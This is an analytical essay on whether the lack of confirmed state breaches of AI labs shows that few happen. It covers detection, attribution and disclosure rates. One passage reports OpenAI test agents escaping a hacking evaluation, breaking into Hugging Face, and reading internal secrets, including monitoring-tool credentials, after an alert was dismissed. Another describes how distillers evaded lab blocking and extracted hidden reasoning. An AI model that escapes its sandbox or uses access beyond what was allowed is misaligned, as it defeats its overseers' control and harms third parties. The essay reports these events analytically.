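By the usual convention, a trial of two equally good treatments also has a 5% chance of a significant result through luck. A nonsignificant result was therefore 95% likely whether or not the treatments differed, so the lack of significance alone was not evidence either way. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's rule, because a significant result from such a trial would not have been evidence either. If f is the chance of a false alarm when nothing has happened, the likelihood ratio for silence is (1 − d)/(1 − f). The simple rule of 1 − d assumes f is zero, which is reasonable as long as governments and companies rarely blame a state for a break-in that did not occur.

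This case was not unusual. Altman and Bland cite a review of 71 trials from 1978 and 1979 that had found no clear effect. Only 30% of the trials were large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference between treatments. Altman and Bland advise anyone who hears that "there is no evidence" to ask first whether there is any information at all. Writing in August 1995, they also questioned whether missing evidence justifies inaction on public health, and one of their examples was the possible spread of mad cow disease to people. Seven months later the British government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease that way. Other dangers they listed, such as electromagnetic fields causing leukemia, have never gained comparable support, so their examples don't justify believing in every unproven danger.

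Goldberg has tried to say more exactly when we can trust silence. Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013) set out his five conditions in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*. A source of news on the subject must exist, and it must cover the subject reliably. It must have had enough time to report, and it must have reported nothing. Finally, if it had reported something, the report would have reached the listener.

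Four of these are easy enough to apply to the labs. Reporters, security companies and prosecutors watch the industry, and a confirmed theft of model weights by a state would make the news. None that meets the strict definition has been reported. Whether enough time has passed depends on the publication lag, which a later calculation accounts for.

Reliable coverage is the doubtful condition. In his newspaper piece, Goldberg contrasts the Eiffel Tower with the conditions in a local prison, which a reader's usual news sources may never report. The theft of a model is like the prison in that outsiders cannot see it happen, but like the tower in that any reporter who learned of it would want to publish. So d depends mostly on what happens before the press gets involved. Pedersen and Kallestrup agree with the philosopher Axel Gelfert that information must also spread beyond whoever first obtains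 it. Hundreds of OpenAI staff knew about the intruder in the company's forum 15 months before the public did. During that time, an outsider who reasoned that news of any such intrusion would have come out was mistaken.

People can also misuse the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence." Pedersen and Kallestrup mention that Donald Rumsfeld, the US defense secretary during the invasion of Iraq, used it against critics who pointed to the lack of evidence for Iraqi weapons of mass destruction. They are inclined to think his use of it was unjustified. United Nations inspectors had been searching the country in the months before the invasion and had some chance of finding such weapons if they existed. Anyone who answers every mention of the labs' clean record with the same slogan should likewise explain who was looking for breaches and how likely they were to find any.

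### From one intrusion to a rate

The calculations so far are about whether something happened. The threat from states depends partly on how often breaches happen, and an empty record can set an upper limit on that rate, though it can't show that the rate is zero.

Surgeons have the same problem when they report a series of operations without a death. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded colleagues who had started reporting such series of a rule from a 1983 paper by the statisticians Hanley and Lippman-Hand, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* After n operations with no deaths, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the death rate is about 3/n, provided n is more than 30. A surgeon who has done 100 operations in a row without a death may therefore still have a true death rate of 3%.

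The 3 comes from asking how high the rate could be before an empty record became surprising. If intrusions arrive at random at a constant rate r per lab-year (one lab exposed for one year), the chance of none in T lab-years is e^(−rT). That chance falls to 5% when rT is about 3. Any higher rate would have produced at least one intrusion more than 95% of the time. But the public sees only the fraction d of intrusions that someone confirms, so the relevant product is r × d × T, and the limit becomes:

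highest rate compatible with silence ≈ 3 / (d × lab-years)

For example, five labs over four years give 20 lab-years. If every intrusion becomes public, the upper limit is 3/20, or 0.15 intrusions per lab-year, for a total of three. If one in ten becomes public, the upper limit is 1.5 per lab-year, for a total of 30. These inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured what share of intrusions at AI labs become public, and someone else might count more labs or fewer years.

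In the second case, the clean record is good evidence against monthly state break-ins at every lab, but not against yearly ones. Neither limit is an estimate of the true rate, because a rate of zero fits the record best.

Some statisticians object to using such limits at all. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative", meaning that analysts should start from what they already know about similar events and report the whole range of uncertainty instead of only a cautious upper limit. Analysts who try to start from no opinion must still choose among several "neutral" assumptions, and with so little data that choice can strongly affect the estimate. With 20 lab-years and d at 1, assuming at the start that all rates are equally plausible gives an average estimate of 0.05 intrusions per lab-year. Another standard neutral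 assumption, the Jeffreys prior, gives half that.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also warns that combining cautious limits makes the final figure more pessimistic than the 5% standard suggests. If a security planner takes the lowest believable d, uses it to get the highest believable rate of theft, and multiplies that rate by the worst believable harm per theft, the result is a bad case much less likely than one in twenty. The upper limit is useful for checking claims that states steal constantly, but it is too pessimistic to use in a budget.

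### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes a constant rate, but states' interest in the labs may well have grown as the models improved. If the rate had doubled each year for four years, the same limit of three intrusions in total would allow 0.32 per lab-year in the last year, about twice the average of 0.15. An empty record from a lab's early, obscure years is also weak evidence of how often states attack it now.

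Wrongly blaming a state for a breach matters less while there are no confirmed cases. It would matter a great deal once the first one appeared, because the estimate should then rise, but not to 100%, since the attribution could be wrong. The reverse error, blaming criminals for a state's work, only lowers d.

A bigger problem is that the formula assumes intrusions are independent, each with its own chance of becoming public. One campaign can hit several labs at once, as the Axios malware could have done. If every state operation reaches all five labs, the record covers four years of campaigns instead of 20 independent lab-years. With d at 1, the limit then rises from 0.15 to 0.75 intrusions per lab-year.

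With d at 0.1, the limit depends on whether the labs' chances of catching the intruder are linked. If each lab has an independent 10% chance of exposing the campaign, the chance that at least one does is about 41%, and the limit is about 1.8 per lab-year, not much higher than the original 1.5. If the labs use the same defenses, so that either all of them catch the intruder or none does, the limit is 7.5 per lab-year.

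The most damaging possibility is that a single method hides every theft. The earlier figure of one in a thousand for three thefts all staying secret when d is 0.9 depends on each theft having an independent chance of becoming known. But a d of 0.9 might instead reflect uncertainty about the thieves' methods, with a 90% chance that labs can catch whatever states use and a 10% chance that states have a technique nobody can detect. In that case, the chance that all three thefts stay secret is 10%, a hundred times higher, and it would still be about 10% for thirty or three hundred thefts.

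In that situation the 95% limit disappears. The chance of silence is at least 10% however high the rate is, so no rate can push it below 5%. The philosopher Elliott Sober, who in 2009 analyzed missing evidence by comparing likelihoods, discussed an example from the physicist Arthur Eddington. A scientist fishes with a net whose holes are two inches wide, catches nothing shorter than two inches, and concludes that the sea contains no smaller fish. To test that conclusion, the scientist would need to examine the net, because another thousand hauls with it would not help.

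## How a state intrusion becomes public, and how often it does not

Nobody has measured d, the chance that someone has publicly confirmed a state intrusion that did happen. It is easier to estimate as the product of the three steps that lead from an intrusion to a confirmed state breach:

d = P(discovered) × P(traced to a state, if discovered) × P(announced, if traced)

Suppose a lab has a 50% chance of discovering a state intruder, investigators have a 50% chance of tracing a discovered intruder to a state, and there is a 40% chance that anyone then announces it. Then d is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.1. None of the three numbers seems especially low, so it is easy to overestimate d when guessing it directly. Each step would have to succeed about 97% of the time for d to reach 0.9, and about 79% of the time for d to reach 0.5.

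Improving one step also cannot make d high if the other steps remain unlikely. If the lab in this example discovered every intruder, d would rise only to 0.2.

The steps can happen in a different order. An intelligence agency might learn from its own spying that a foreign service has a lab's files and warn the lab, which would then know the culprit before finding the intrusion. The formula still works, because a confirmed state breach requires all three steps.

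### Discovery

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) has the best-known figures on how long intruders go unnoticed. It draws on more than 500,000 hours that Mandiant, which Google owns, spent investigating break-ins for clients in 2025. The median dwell time, from an intruder's entry to discovery, was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who get hired by foreign companies under false identities.

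Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of the investigations, outsiders alerted them in 34%, and the attackers announced themselves in the other 14%. Spies have no reason to announce themselves, and excluding those cases, outsiders supplied the first evidence in about 40% of the remaining investigations. These figures cover every kind of attacker, so the share for spies may differ, but they suggest that even a well-defended lab depends partly on a warning from the FBI or from a security company that has seen the same intruder elsewhere.

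Some spies stay hidden for much longer than 122 days. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes a campaign against American law firms, software providers and technology companies. The intruders used BRICKSTORM, a backdoor program that let them keep returning to a network. Google's investigators, who suspect groups linked to China, found that the intruders had gone undetected for a mean of 393 days. A few very long cases can raise a mean, so this figure is not directly comparable with Mandiant's medians.

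Evidence is also lost during such delays. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) notes that companies commonly keep their logs for 90 days, so by the time a victim found BRICKSTORM, the record of how the intruders got in had often gone. In several cases the intruders had already removed the backdoor, and investigators found it only by searching old backups. Google warned that companies might keep uncovering traces of the campaign for at least two years, according to Gizmodo's *Google Warns That China-Linked Malware Will Haunt Networks for Years*.

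Even 393 days is probably too short for estimating d, because investigators can measure dwell time only for intruders they have found. Suppose states began breaking into companies at a steady pace four years ago, and each intruder stays until discovered. Suppose the chance of discovery is the same every day and discovery takes three years on average. By now the victims would have found about 45% of the intruders. Most of those would have been found early, so their average dwell time would be about 390 days, even though the true average is 1,095.

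An observed average of 393 days is compatible with victims having missed more than half of the intrusions, though it does not show that the BRICKSTORM intruders' true average was three years. If the true average were 393 days, victims would by now have found about 74% of the intrusions from the past four years, and the rest would still be secret only because not enough time had passed.

Both calculations favor the defenders in one respect, because an intruder who copies the important files within a week, deletes their tools and leaves gives the victim far less to find than one who stays for a year.

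A leading AI lab differs from a typical Mandiant client. It probably has better security staff than most law firms, but it also attracts more capable attackers, and general statistics can't show which matters more. The figures may also go out of date quickly. Victims were the first to discover 52% of intrusions in 2025, up from 43% in 2024, and AI now helps defenders search enormous logs. AI also helps intruders. International Business Times' *Chinese Hackers Are Putting AI On Networks They Breach* (2026) reports that, according to Google, hackers linked to China are installing AI models on cloud networks they have broken into, which makes their activity harder to detect.

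Dwell-time statistics are least useful for spies who work for the organization they target. OpenAI's staff found the hidden recorder quickly, but if prosecutors are right about Alfozan's other recordings, most of the recording went unnoticed until investigators searched his computer.

### Why criminals and mistakes fill the public record

Extortionists cannot get paid without their victims learning of the attack. In Mandiant's ransomware cases, in which criminals typically lock up a company's data and demand money, the attackers notified the victim 44% of the time. They also often threaten to publish stolen data, so a company that refuses to pay may lose control over whether the public finds out.

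Careless configuration also becomes public because security researchers look for it. In January 2025, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek became famous for its models, researchers at the security company Wiz found one of its databases open to anyone on the internet. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys. Wiz told DeepSeek, which closed the database. Wiz then published the finding, and the publicity was part of what it gained from the search.

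DeepSeek left the database open by mistake, and intelligence agencies could have read it too. The public does not know whether anyone else copied the data before Wiz found it. If a government had found it first, the case would probably still have been recorded as careless configuration.

The theft of customer data is hard to keep quiet because companies often have a legal duty to tell the people affected. In November 2025 an attacker broke into Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used on its website for developers, and took the names and email addresses of some OpenAI customers. Mixpanel gave OpenAI the affected data on November 25, and OpenAI announced the breach the next day. The attacker did not get into OpenAI's systems or take any chats or model weights. OpenAI's notice did not identify the attacker.

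These differences can severely distort the public record. Suppose extortionists and states each break into ten AI companies, and nine of the extortion cases become public but only one of the state cases does. The public might conclude that extortionists are nine times as active as states. But the public record would look the same if there had been only one state intrusion, carried out carelessly. The mix of public cases is therefore a poor guide to the mix of all cases, and it is equally poor evidence that many hidden state cases exist.

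Mandiant's caseload gives a somewhat less distorted picture, since a client can hire investigators without telling the public. Of the attacker groups Mandiant observed in 2025, 41% sought money and 16% engaged in espionage, compared with 55% and 8% the year before. Criminal groups therefore outnumber espionage groups even in this caseload, but the percentages are shares of groups rather than intrusions, and victims have to notice something before they call Mandiant.

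Criminals who privately sell stolen files or access to a network have as much reason to stay hidden as spies do, and Mandiant found financially motivated groups using victims' own software to avoid detection, a method spies also use. Some state hackers, meanwhile, are easy to notice. The North Korean group behind the Axios malware put it into a hugely popular package, where it was unlikely to stay hidden.

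Some espionage is clumsy. *A tale of two cybers* (Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, 2020) describes a campaign against Tibetan activists that cost roughly $1,000 and showed only basic technical skill. Nobody has established who ran it, but the researchers who exposed it suspected a low-level contractor. A lab would have a good chance of catching an operator like that, so d is probably much higher for careless state groups than for the best ones.

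### Attribution

Analysts identify hacking groups largely by habits, such as reusing the same tools and servers. The BRICKSTORM intruders left few such clues. In the samples that Google's investigators recovered, the intruders had never used the same internet domain to control the backdoor at two victims. They did one part of their work mainly between 01:00 and 10:00 UTC, which is 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. in Beijing, but also in Singapore and Perth. Google attributes the campaign to UNC5221 and related groups. Its team is one of the best equipped in the world and has investigated many victims, but it still describes these groups' ties to China as suspected. Others have treated UNC5221 as the same group as Silk Typhoon, but Google currently does not.

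Maschmeyer and his colleagues collected 629 public reports on targeted hacking that security companies issued between 2009 and 2018. In about half of the cases, the companies tied the operation to a particular state with reasonable confidence. This is only a rough estimate of how often attribution of state operations succeeds. The true rate could be higher, because some of the cases were probably the work of criminals, or lower, because the companies prefer to publish about well-known attackers and leave out many intrusions that they could not trace to anyone.

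A recent intrusion shows how a capable victim can fail to identify the culprit. In July 2026 someone broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a large public library of AI models and datasets. Hugging Face is not a frontier lab, and the culprit was not a state, but the culprit later confessed, so outsiders can compare the victim's findings with what happened.

The intrusion lasted from July 11 to July 13. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced it on July 16 and described the intruder as an autonomous system of AI agents. The company had detected the break-in itself and had a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions, which it analyzed with AI in hours instead of days. It still did not know which AI model the agents ran on, and it did not name who was behind them. It had brought in outside specialists and reported the break-in to law enforcement.

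On July 21 OpenAI announced that the intruder was its own models, which had escaped from a test of their hacking abilities. Hugging Face co-founder Clement Delangue then said that his company had suspected a frontier lab because the agent was so sophisticated (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). The suspicion was correct, but it was confirmed only because OpenAI came forward, which an intelligence agency would not have done.

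Only five days passed between Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's, so the specialists and the police had little time. They might eventually have identified OpenAI, especially with help from the companies whose services the agents had used. The case shows that a victim can discover an intruder quickly, keep excellent records and still be unable to name the culprit within the first week or so.

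Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent first tried to break out of its test environment around July 9, and that OpenAI did not realize the agent was responsible for the hack until after Hugging Face's post a week later. Staff found clues in OpenAI's logs on the weekend of July 18, and the two companies first spoke about the hack around July 20. OpenAI said the reporting contained "several inaccuracies" but did not list any when asked.

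OpenAI's technical report, published in August, disclosed earlier warnings. A monitoring tool had raised an alert on June 27, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On-call staff traced the suspicious activity to test agents and decided that the test could continue. Another team had noticed related behavior a month before that. In July, the agents also got into OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the monitoring tool. The company wrote that, in hindsight, some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

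A lab that overlooked its own runaway agents might still notice a foreign spy. The agents started inside OpenAI's network, whereas a hacker has to get in first and may set off alarms on the way. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, so its staff expected to see hacking. Models under evaluation also ran on a separate system that OpenAI did not monitor by default, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*. The systems that hold finished models may well have had closer supervision.

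Other differences suggest that a spy would have been harder to catch. The agents were trying to pass a test and carried out thousands of actions at high speed over a few days. A professional spy would have worked more slowly and tried harder to look like an ordinary employee. People familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company often runs several evaluations at once, which produce so much data that staff sometimes struggle to keep up. This unusual but harmless activity would help hide an intruder.

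The June alert is probably the part of the case most relevant to state intrusions. The monitoring tool detected something odd, but the people who investigated found an innocent explanation for the agents' activity and left them running. Investigators could make the same judgment about a state operator whose traffic resembled a test. OpenAI later paused some of its model work to re-evaluate its safety practices, so it may now treat such alerts with more suspicion than it did in June.

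When an employee steals information, identifying the thief may be easier than establishing whether he worked for a state. Investigators in the Alfozan case have a suspect, his computer and a list of his contacts, but by early December they had not charged him with working for a government.

### Publication

A lab that has traced an intruder to a foreign government can often choose whether to tell the public. An announcement can frighten customers and investors, invite lawsuits and alert the intruder that the lab is watching. OpenAI did not tell the public about the intruder in its forum, and the news came out in a newspaper more than a year later.

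Labs also have reasons to disclose intrusions. They may need to warn customers or other companies, and they may prefer to announce a breach before a journalist reports it. A theft by a foreign intelligence service is less embarrassing than one by an amateur, and an American lab that wants tighter controls on China has a political reason to publicize a Chinese theft. Microsoft announced the Russian intrusion into its email a week after detecting it. OpenAI disclosed the failed phishing of its employees, the Axios incident and the Mixpanel breach without waiting for a leak.

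In those three cases, however, OpenAI could say that its defenses had worked, that it had found no sign of theft, or that the break-in had happened at a supplier. The forum intrusion was more embarrassing, and OpenAI stayed silent. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the list omits any intrusion that OpenAI has kept secret. But a company's openness about incidents that did little damage is weak evidence that it would announce a serious one.

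Governments have different reasons for silence. Officials who name a culprit may reveal how they know, and the foreign intelligence service can then shut off that source. Officials may also want to keep watching the intruder, or to raise the matter privately when it suits them. They are more likely to speak when they want to warn other targets, justify sanctions or prosecute someone they can arrest. The FBI arrested Alfozan about nine days after OpenAI's staff found the recorder, and the Justice Department announced the arrest. They would have had less reason to hurry if the case had involved a hacker in a foreign capital.

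Security companies also publish reports on intrusions, but they know about many more than they describe. Maschmeyer and his colleagues argue that the companies' public reports are mainly advertising. The companies sell fuller reports and protection services, and a free report on a dramatic intrusion shows customers what their analysts can do. They are therefore more likely to report publicly on an operation if it used a new technique, hit a prominent victim or came from a notorious attacker.

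To test this, Maschmeyer and his colleagues counted how many of the 629 commercial reports discussed attacks on civil society, meaning activists, journalists and nonprofit groups that cannot afford such services. Only 82, or 13%, did, and 22 made these attacks their main subject. The gap is clearest for APT28, a hacking group run by Russia's military intelligence service. In one of its phishing campaigns, 21% of the targets belonged to civil society and 24% to governments. Yet only 15 of the 57 commercial reports on the group mentioned civil society.

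Researchers at Citizen Lab, a group at the University of Toronto, exposed the $1,000 campaign against Tibetan activists before any security company had reported on it. One company reported on the same attacker six months later, after the attacker had become more sophisticated.

The commercial reports also concentrated on a few countries. China, Russia and Iran accounted for 88% of the attacks on civil society that these reports attributed to a state. In the 71 reports that Maschmeyer and his colleagues collected from independent researchers, other states, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, accounted for more attacks than those three. Someone who relied on commercial reports would have had little idea that Gulf governments were active.

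The study compares one set of published reports with another, so it cannot show how many intrusions appear in neither. The independent researchers are also biased, since they set out to study attacks on civil society. Deibert directs Citizen Lab, which supplied all three of the study's detailed cases. But the main finding is hard to dismiss, because security companies had clear evidence of some attacks on activists and left them out of their reports.

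The implication for AI labs is less clear. Labs are rich and famous, and a Chinese or Russian intrusion at one would be good advertising for the investigators, so the bias that hides attacks on activists should favor a report on a lab. But investigators usually work for the victim, who can insist on anonymity. Google's BRICKSTORM report named a suspected country and described the intruders' methods at length, but identified none of the victims. Nothing suggests that an AI lab was among them. If one was, the public record would be the same as it is now, and the intrusion would not count as a confirmed breach of that lab, even though Google had discovered, attributed and written about it.

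Disclosure laws would not necessarily make a theft of model weights public. Most breach-notification laws apply to leaks of personal data, and a thief can copy a model without accessing any. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed requiring large developers to report stolen weights to a government agency within 15 days of discovering the theft. Those reports would be exempt from public-records laws, so they would mainly inform the government. The proposal's definition of a reportable incident also excludes the theft of algorithmic secrets.

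### A range for d

The evidence supports only rough numbers for each step. The values below are judgments for a case in which a state group breaks into a lab's network and takes something important.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone has discovered the intrusion by now | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Investigators have traced it to a state | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| The victim, a government or a court has said so | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
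| d | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.38 |

The high value for discovery is a little above the 74% implied by taking BRICKSTORM's average at face value. The low value allows for intruders who leave early or hide better. The middle value for attribution is close to the share of commercial reports that named a state. A lab could identify the state more often than that with help from Google or the FBI, and less often if the intruder's agents show few recognizable human habits.

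Reaching either end of the bottom row requires being pessimistic about all three steps or optimistic about all three. A range of about 0.05 to 0.3 is easier to defend, with 0.1 as a reasonable middle value. However, the steps tend to fail together, because a group skilled enough to avoid discovery for years is also likely to leave little evidence of its identity. For the best intelligence agencies, d could therefore be below 0.05.

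The value of d also depends on what the thief takes. A theft of weights is easier to notice than most, and many people at the lab and in the government would learn of it, so one of them might talk to a reporter. For weights, d is therefore toward the top of the range, and it could be higher if the labs watch outgoing data closely. For an algorithmic secret that an employee passes on in conversation, d is probably close to zero.

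Publication is the least likely step in a network intrusion becoming public. RAND's experts said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had stayed secret. Somebody must have discovered and attributed those attacks for the experts to know about them, but they were not made public. If "vast majority" means 80%, the chance of publication is 0.2, the low value in the table. The chance may be higher for AI labs, because journalists follow them closely and because RAND's experts work with secrets, so they may know of more unpublished attacks than is typical.

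When a state recruits an employee or overhears conversations, the lab is probably less likely to discover the theft than it is to become public once discovered, because the lab may never learn that it has lost anything. Labs can make themselves more likely to discover either kind of theft by spending more on security. The chance that a discovered theft becomes public depends on what executives and officials decide to say. However good the labs' security becomes, d, the overall chance that a theft becomes public, cannot exceed that chance.

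## How long and how strongly states have wanted what AI labs hold

A low d explains why thefts might stay secret, but there may also have been few thefts to discover. If governments became interested in the labs only recently, they could be a serious threat today even though no one has had time to confirm a breach. If they can get what they want without breaking in, they may not have tried very hard. Premise 2 assumes that states have had both the time and a reason to steal.

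### When the interest began

States wanted AI long before they had much reason to want anything from a particular lab. In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's leading center of AI innovation by 2030. That September, Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. OpenAI was then a small nonprofit that published most of its research, and DeepMind published much of its own, so a foreign government could read much of what they knew for free.

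In American prosecutions from those years, people were accused of taking AI secrets to Chinese companies, with no sign that the Chinese government had sent them. In July 2018 and January 2019 prosecutors charged two Apple engineers, Xiaolang Zhang and Jizhong Chen, with stealing secrets about self-driving cars. Zhang was leaving for a Chinese car company, and Chen had applied to one. Both were charged with ordinary trade secret theft, which requires no link to a government.

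The labs began withholding more valuable things around 2020. In June of that year, OpenAI started selling access to GPT-3, a language model whose weights it did not release. A year later, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which has Chinese government support, announced a model that it said was ten times as large. In October 2021, the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center named AI as one of five fields in which it would focus on warning companies about foreign theft. Ding began copying Google's files in May 2022. That October, the US government restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, which gave China another reason to look for shortcuts.

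After ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, the labs became more secretive as their technology became more valuable. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size and training method. SweetSpecter's phishing of OpenAI staff in 2024 is the first publicly known attempt on a frontier lab that may have come from a state. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* quotes a 2025 US intelligence assessment that China "almost certainly" has a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. The assessment is weak evidence about espionage because it largely restates a goal China published eight years earlier.

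States may therefore plausibly have begun wanting what AI labs hold as early as 2021, when a state-backed Chinese lab was already building models like GPT-3 and US counterintelligence was warning AI companies. They may have begun as late as 2024, but a much later date is hard to defend unless SweetSpecter was not working for a state. Both years are rough, and official warnings are an imperfect guide because they show when American officials became worried, which could be well before or after foreign spies received their instructions.

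### Why the starting year matters

The lack of confirmed breaches is less informative if states have wanted what AI labs hold for a shorter time. They would have had less time to steal anything, and more of whatever they had stolen would be too recent to have become public.

Suppose that states have stolen something important from the labs about once a year since they became interested. Suppose also that a fifth of these thefts eventually become public, after an average delay of two years, slightly longer than in either the Ding case or the OpenAI forum case. If the thefts began in early 2021, there would have been about six by now, and we would expect 0.8 of them to be public. The chance that we would have heard of none is 44%. If they began in early 2024, there would have been about three, and we would expect 0.3 to be public. The chance that we would have heard of none is then 75%.

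Someone might start out thinking that thefts at this rate are as likely as no thefts at all. The lack of confirmed breaches should then lower their estimate that states are stealing from 50% to about 31% if they assume the early start, but only to about 43% if they assume the late one. The late start halves the period, which cuts the number of thefts we should have heard about by almost two thirds.

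The real delays could be much longer than two years, because we know only about the cases that have already become public. *Chinese Nation-State Threat Activity Falls Sharply in Q2 and Q3 2026* (Coker, 2026) mentions Weaver Ant, a group linked to China that stayed inside an Asian telecommunications company for more than four years before anyone found it. ChatGPT has been public for only about that long. Recruiting an employee can also take years, so a government that decided in 2023 to place someone in a lab might only recently have begun to receive anything.

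A late start is reassuring about how much states have taken so far, but not about how much they will take next year.

### Distillation and the Chinese government

The best-documented Chinese interest in American labs is in distillation. According to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers noticed in 2024 that people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek were extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's paid interface for software developers. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, more than 13 million of them by MiniMax. OpenAI and Google described similar activity.

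On September 8, 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a joint advisory. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and listed the American models each had targeted. The agencies alleged that DeepSeek had run organized campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok since late 2024, and that Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. Moonshot had distilled 18 American models, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*.

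The agencies also explained how the companies avoided being blocked. They spread their requests over many accounts and sent them through cloud providers and resellers that removed identifying details. A gray market of relay services, known as transfer stations, hid which country the requests came from. When a lab closed one route, the system automatically switched to another. Some prompts asked a model to imagine and narrate the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, to extract the detailed reasoning that labs hide from customers.

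This is strong evidence that Chinese companies want the capabilities of American models. The labs can see the traffic, the agencies can add their own intelligence, and their accusations are specific enough for the companies to dispute. None of the six answered The Next Web's questions, and a Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the advisory as an attack on China's AI development. The agencies acknowledged that distillation is common and often legitimate, but objected to the scale of the campaigns and the deception involved.

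It is much weaker evidence about the Chinese government. The agencies wrote only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". Officials in Beijing could have learned of them from the news, since the labs had made their accusations seven months earlier. The US government is competing with China and has little reason to understate Beijing's role, so its caution suggests that it lacked evidence that Beijing directed the campaigns, or at least evidence it was willing to publish.

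News coverage has often blurred this distinction. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused entities "principally based in China" of distillation, as WYSU (2026) reported. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) called the entities "China-backed actors".

The companies do have ties to the government, though. Just Security cites dozens of Chinese military procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models, and US officials have said that DeepSeek willingly supports military and intelligence work. China's 2017 intelligence law also requires organizations to assist the state's intelligence services. The government therefore benefits from distillation and could probably demand the results. But its purchases do not show that it directed the distillation, and the six companies had obvious commercial reasons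 to distill American models on their own.

### What CrowdStrike counted

Break-ins would be better evidence of what states want, because government hackers carry out many of them. In a June report, the security company CrowdStrike (2026) attributed more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted intrusions against technology companies to groups linked to China. Its announcement was titled "China Steals AI Capabilities It Can't Build".

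The figure covers April 2025 to March 2026. "Technology" includes hardware makers, IT services and consulting, semiconductors and software, so frontier labs are at most a tiny part of it. In TechInformed's full breakdown, China accounted for 58.5%, North Korea for 22%, Iran for 14.6% and Russia for 4.9%. CrowdStrike's announcement gave these shares without a total. They are consistent with as few as 41 intrusions (24, 9, 6 and 2), but also with larger totals.

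CrowdStrike left one North Korean group, Famous Chollima, out of the breakdown because its many operations would have skewed the results. The group runs an IT worker scheme and accounted for 47% of all state-sponsored intrusions in which a person actively operated inside a technology company's systems. If that figure and the breakdown cover the same kind of intrusion, which is not certain, adding the group back would lower China's share to about 31% and raise North Korea's to about 59%. There are good reasons to count job fraud separately from hacking, but which country ranks first may depend on that choice.

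The evidence that these hackers wanted AI is thin. CrowdStrike claimed less in its summary than in its headline, reasoning that AI is "likely a high-value target" because China seeks technological self-sufficiency. In the summary's examples, one group went after mail systems in East and Southeast Asia to reach government communications, another tried common passwords at more than 340 mostly American organizations, and a third kept long-term access to North American technology companies. According to Claims Journal's *Chinese Hackers Pose Biggest Espionage Threat to Tech Firms, CrowdStrike Says* (2026), CrowdStrike did not name the companies that hackers had targeted, although one of its executives mentioned a threat to the frontier labs.

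CrowdStrike also sells protection against such attacks, and it sees mainly what happens to its own customers. By contrast, Coker reports that another security company, Trellix, saw its detections of Chinese state activity fall by 41.4% from April to September 2026, and that transport, shipping and telecommunications made up more than half of the campaign activity it detected from all states. Trellix warned that the fall might reflect a change in methods or in what it could see. The two companies counted different things over mostly different months, so their findings do not contradict each other. Together they support the claim that China-linked groups often break into technology companies, but they provide very little evidence of how often anyone tries to break into an AI lab.

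### False applicants and false colleagues

Anthropic had to describe its risks to investors before selling shares to the public in November 2026. According to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), the company wrote that it had been a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. It also warned that governments and competitors might pressure its staff after they joined.

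The sentence about false applicants in Anthropic's S-1 is more reliable than an ordinary warning about what might go wrong, because it describes something that had already happened, and a company can face legal trouble for misleading investors about its past. Companies often pad such filings with remote dangers to protect themselves from lawsuits. Anthropic's discussion of risks fills about 94 of roughly 300 pages and includes human extinction, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

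The quoted sentence does not identify who sent the applicants. North Korean IT workers are an obvious possibility, since they apply to technology companies in large numbers. They would count as state operators, but they mainly want a salary to send home, and a frontier lab pays very well. Their jobs could still give North Korea a way to steal secrets, and the FBI warned in January 2025 that such workers had copied sensitive data from employers. The filing is good evidence that people tried to get inside Anthropic, but much weaker evidence that a government was trying to get its models.

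The labs' hiring also suggests that they take espionage seriously. Constantin, relaying a Financial Times investigation, reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence for jobs that involve monitoring its own staff. Hiring these people costs more than issuing a warning, so it is better evidence of what executives believe. But executives may also be trying to reassure investors and government customers, or they may be wrong about the danger.

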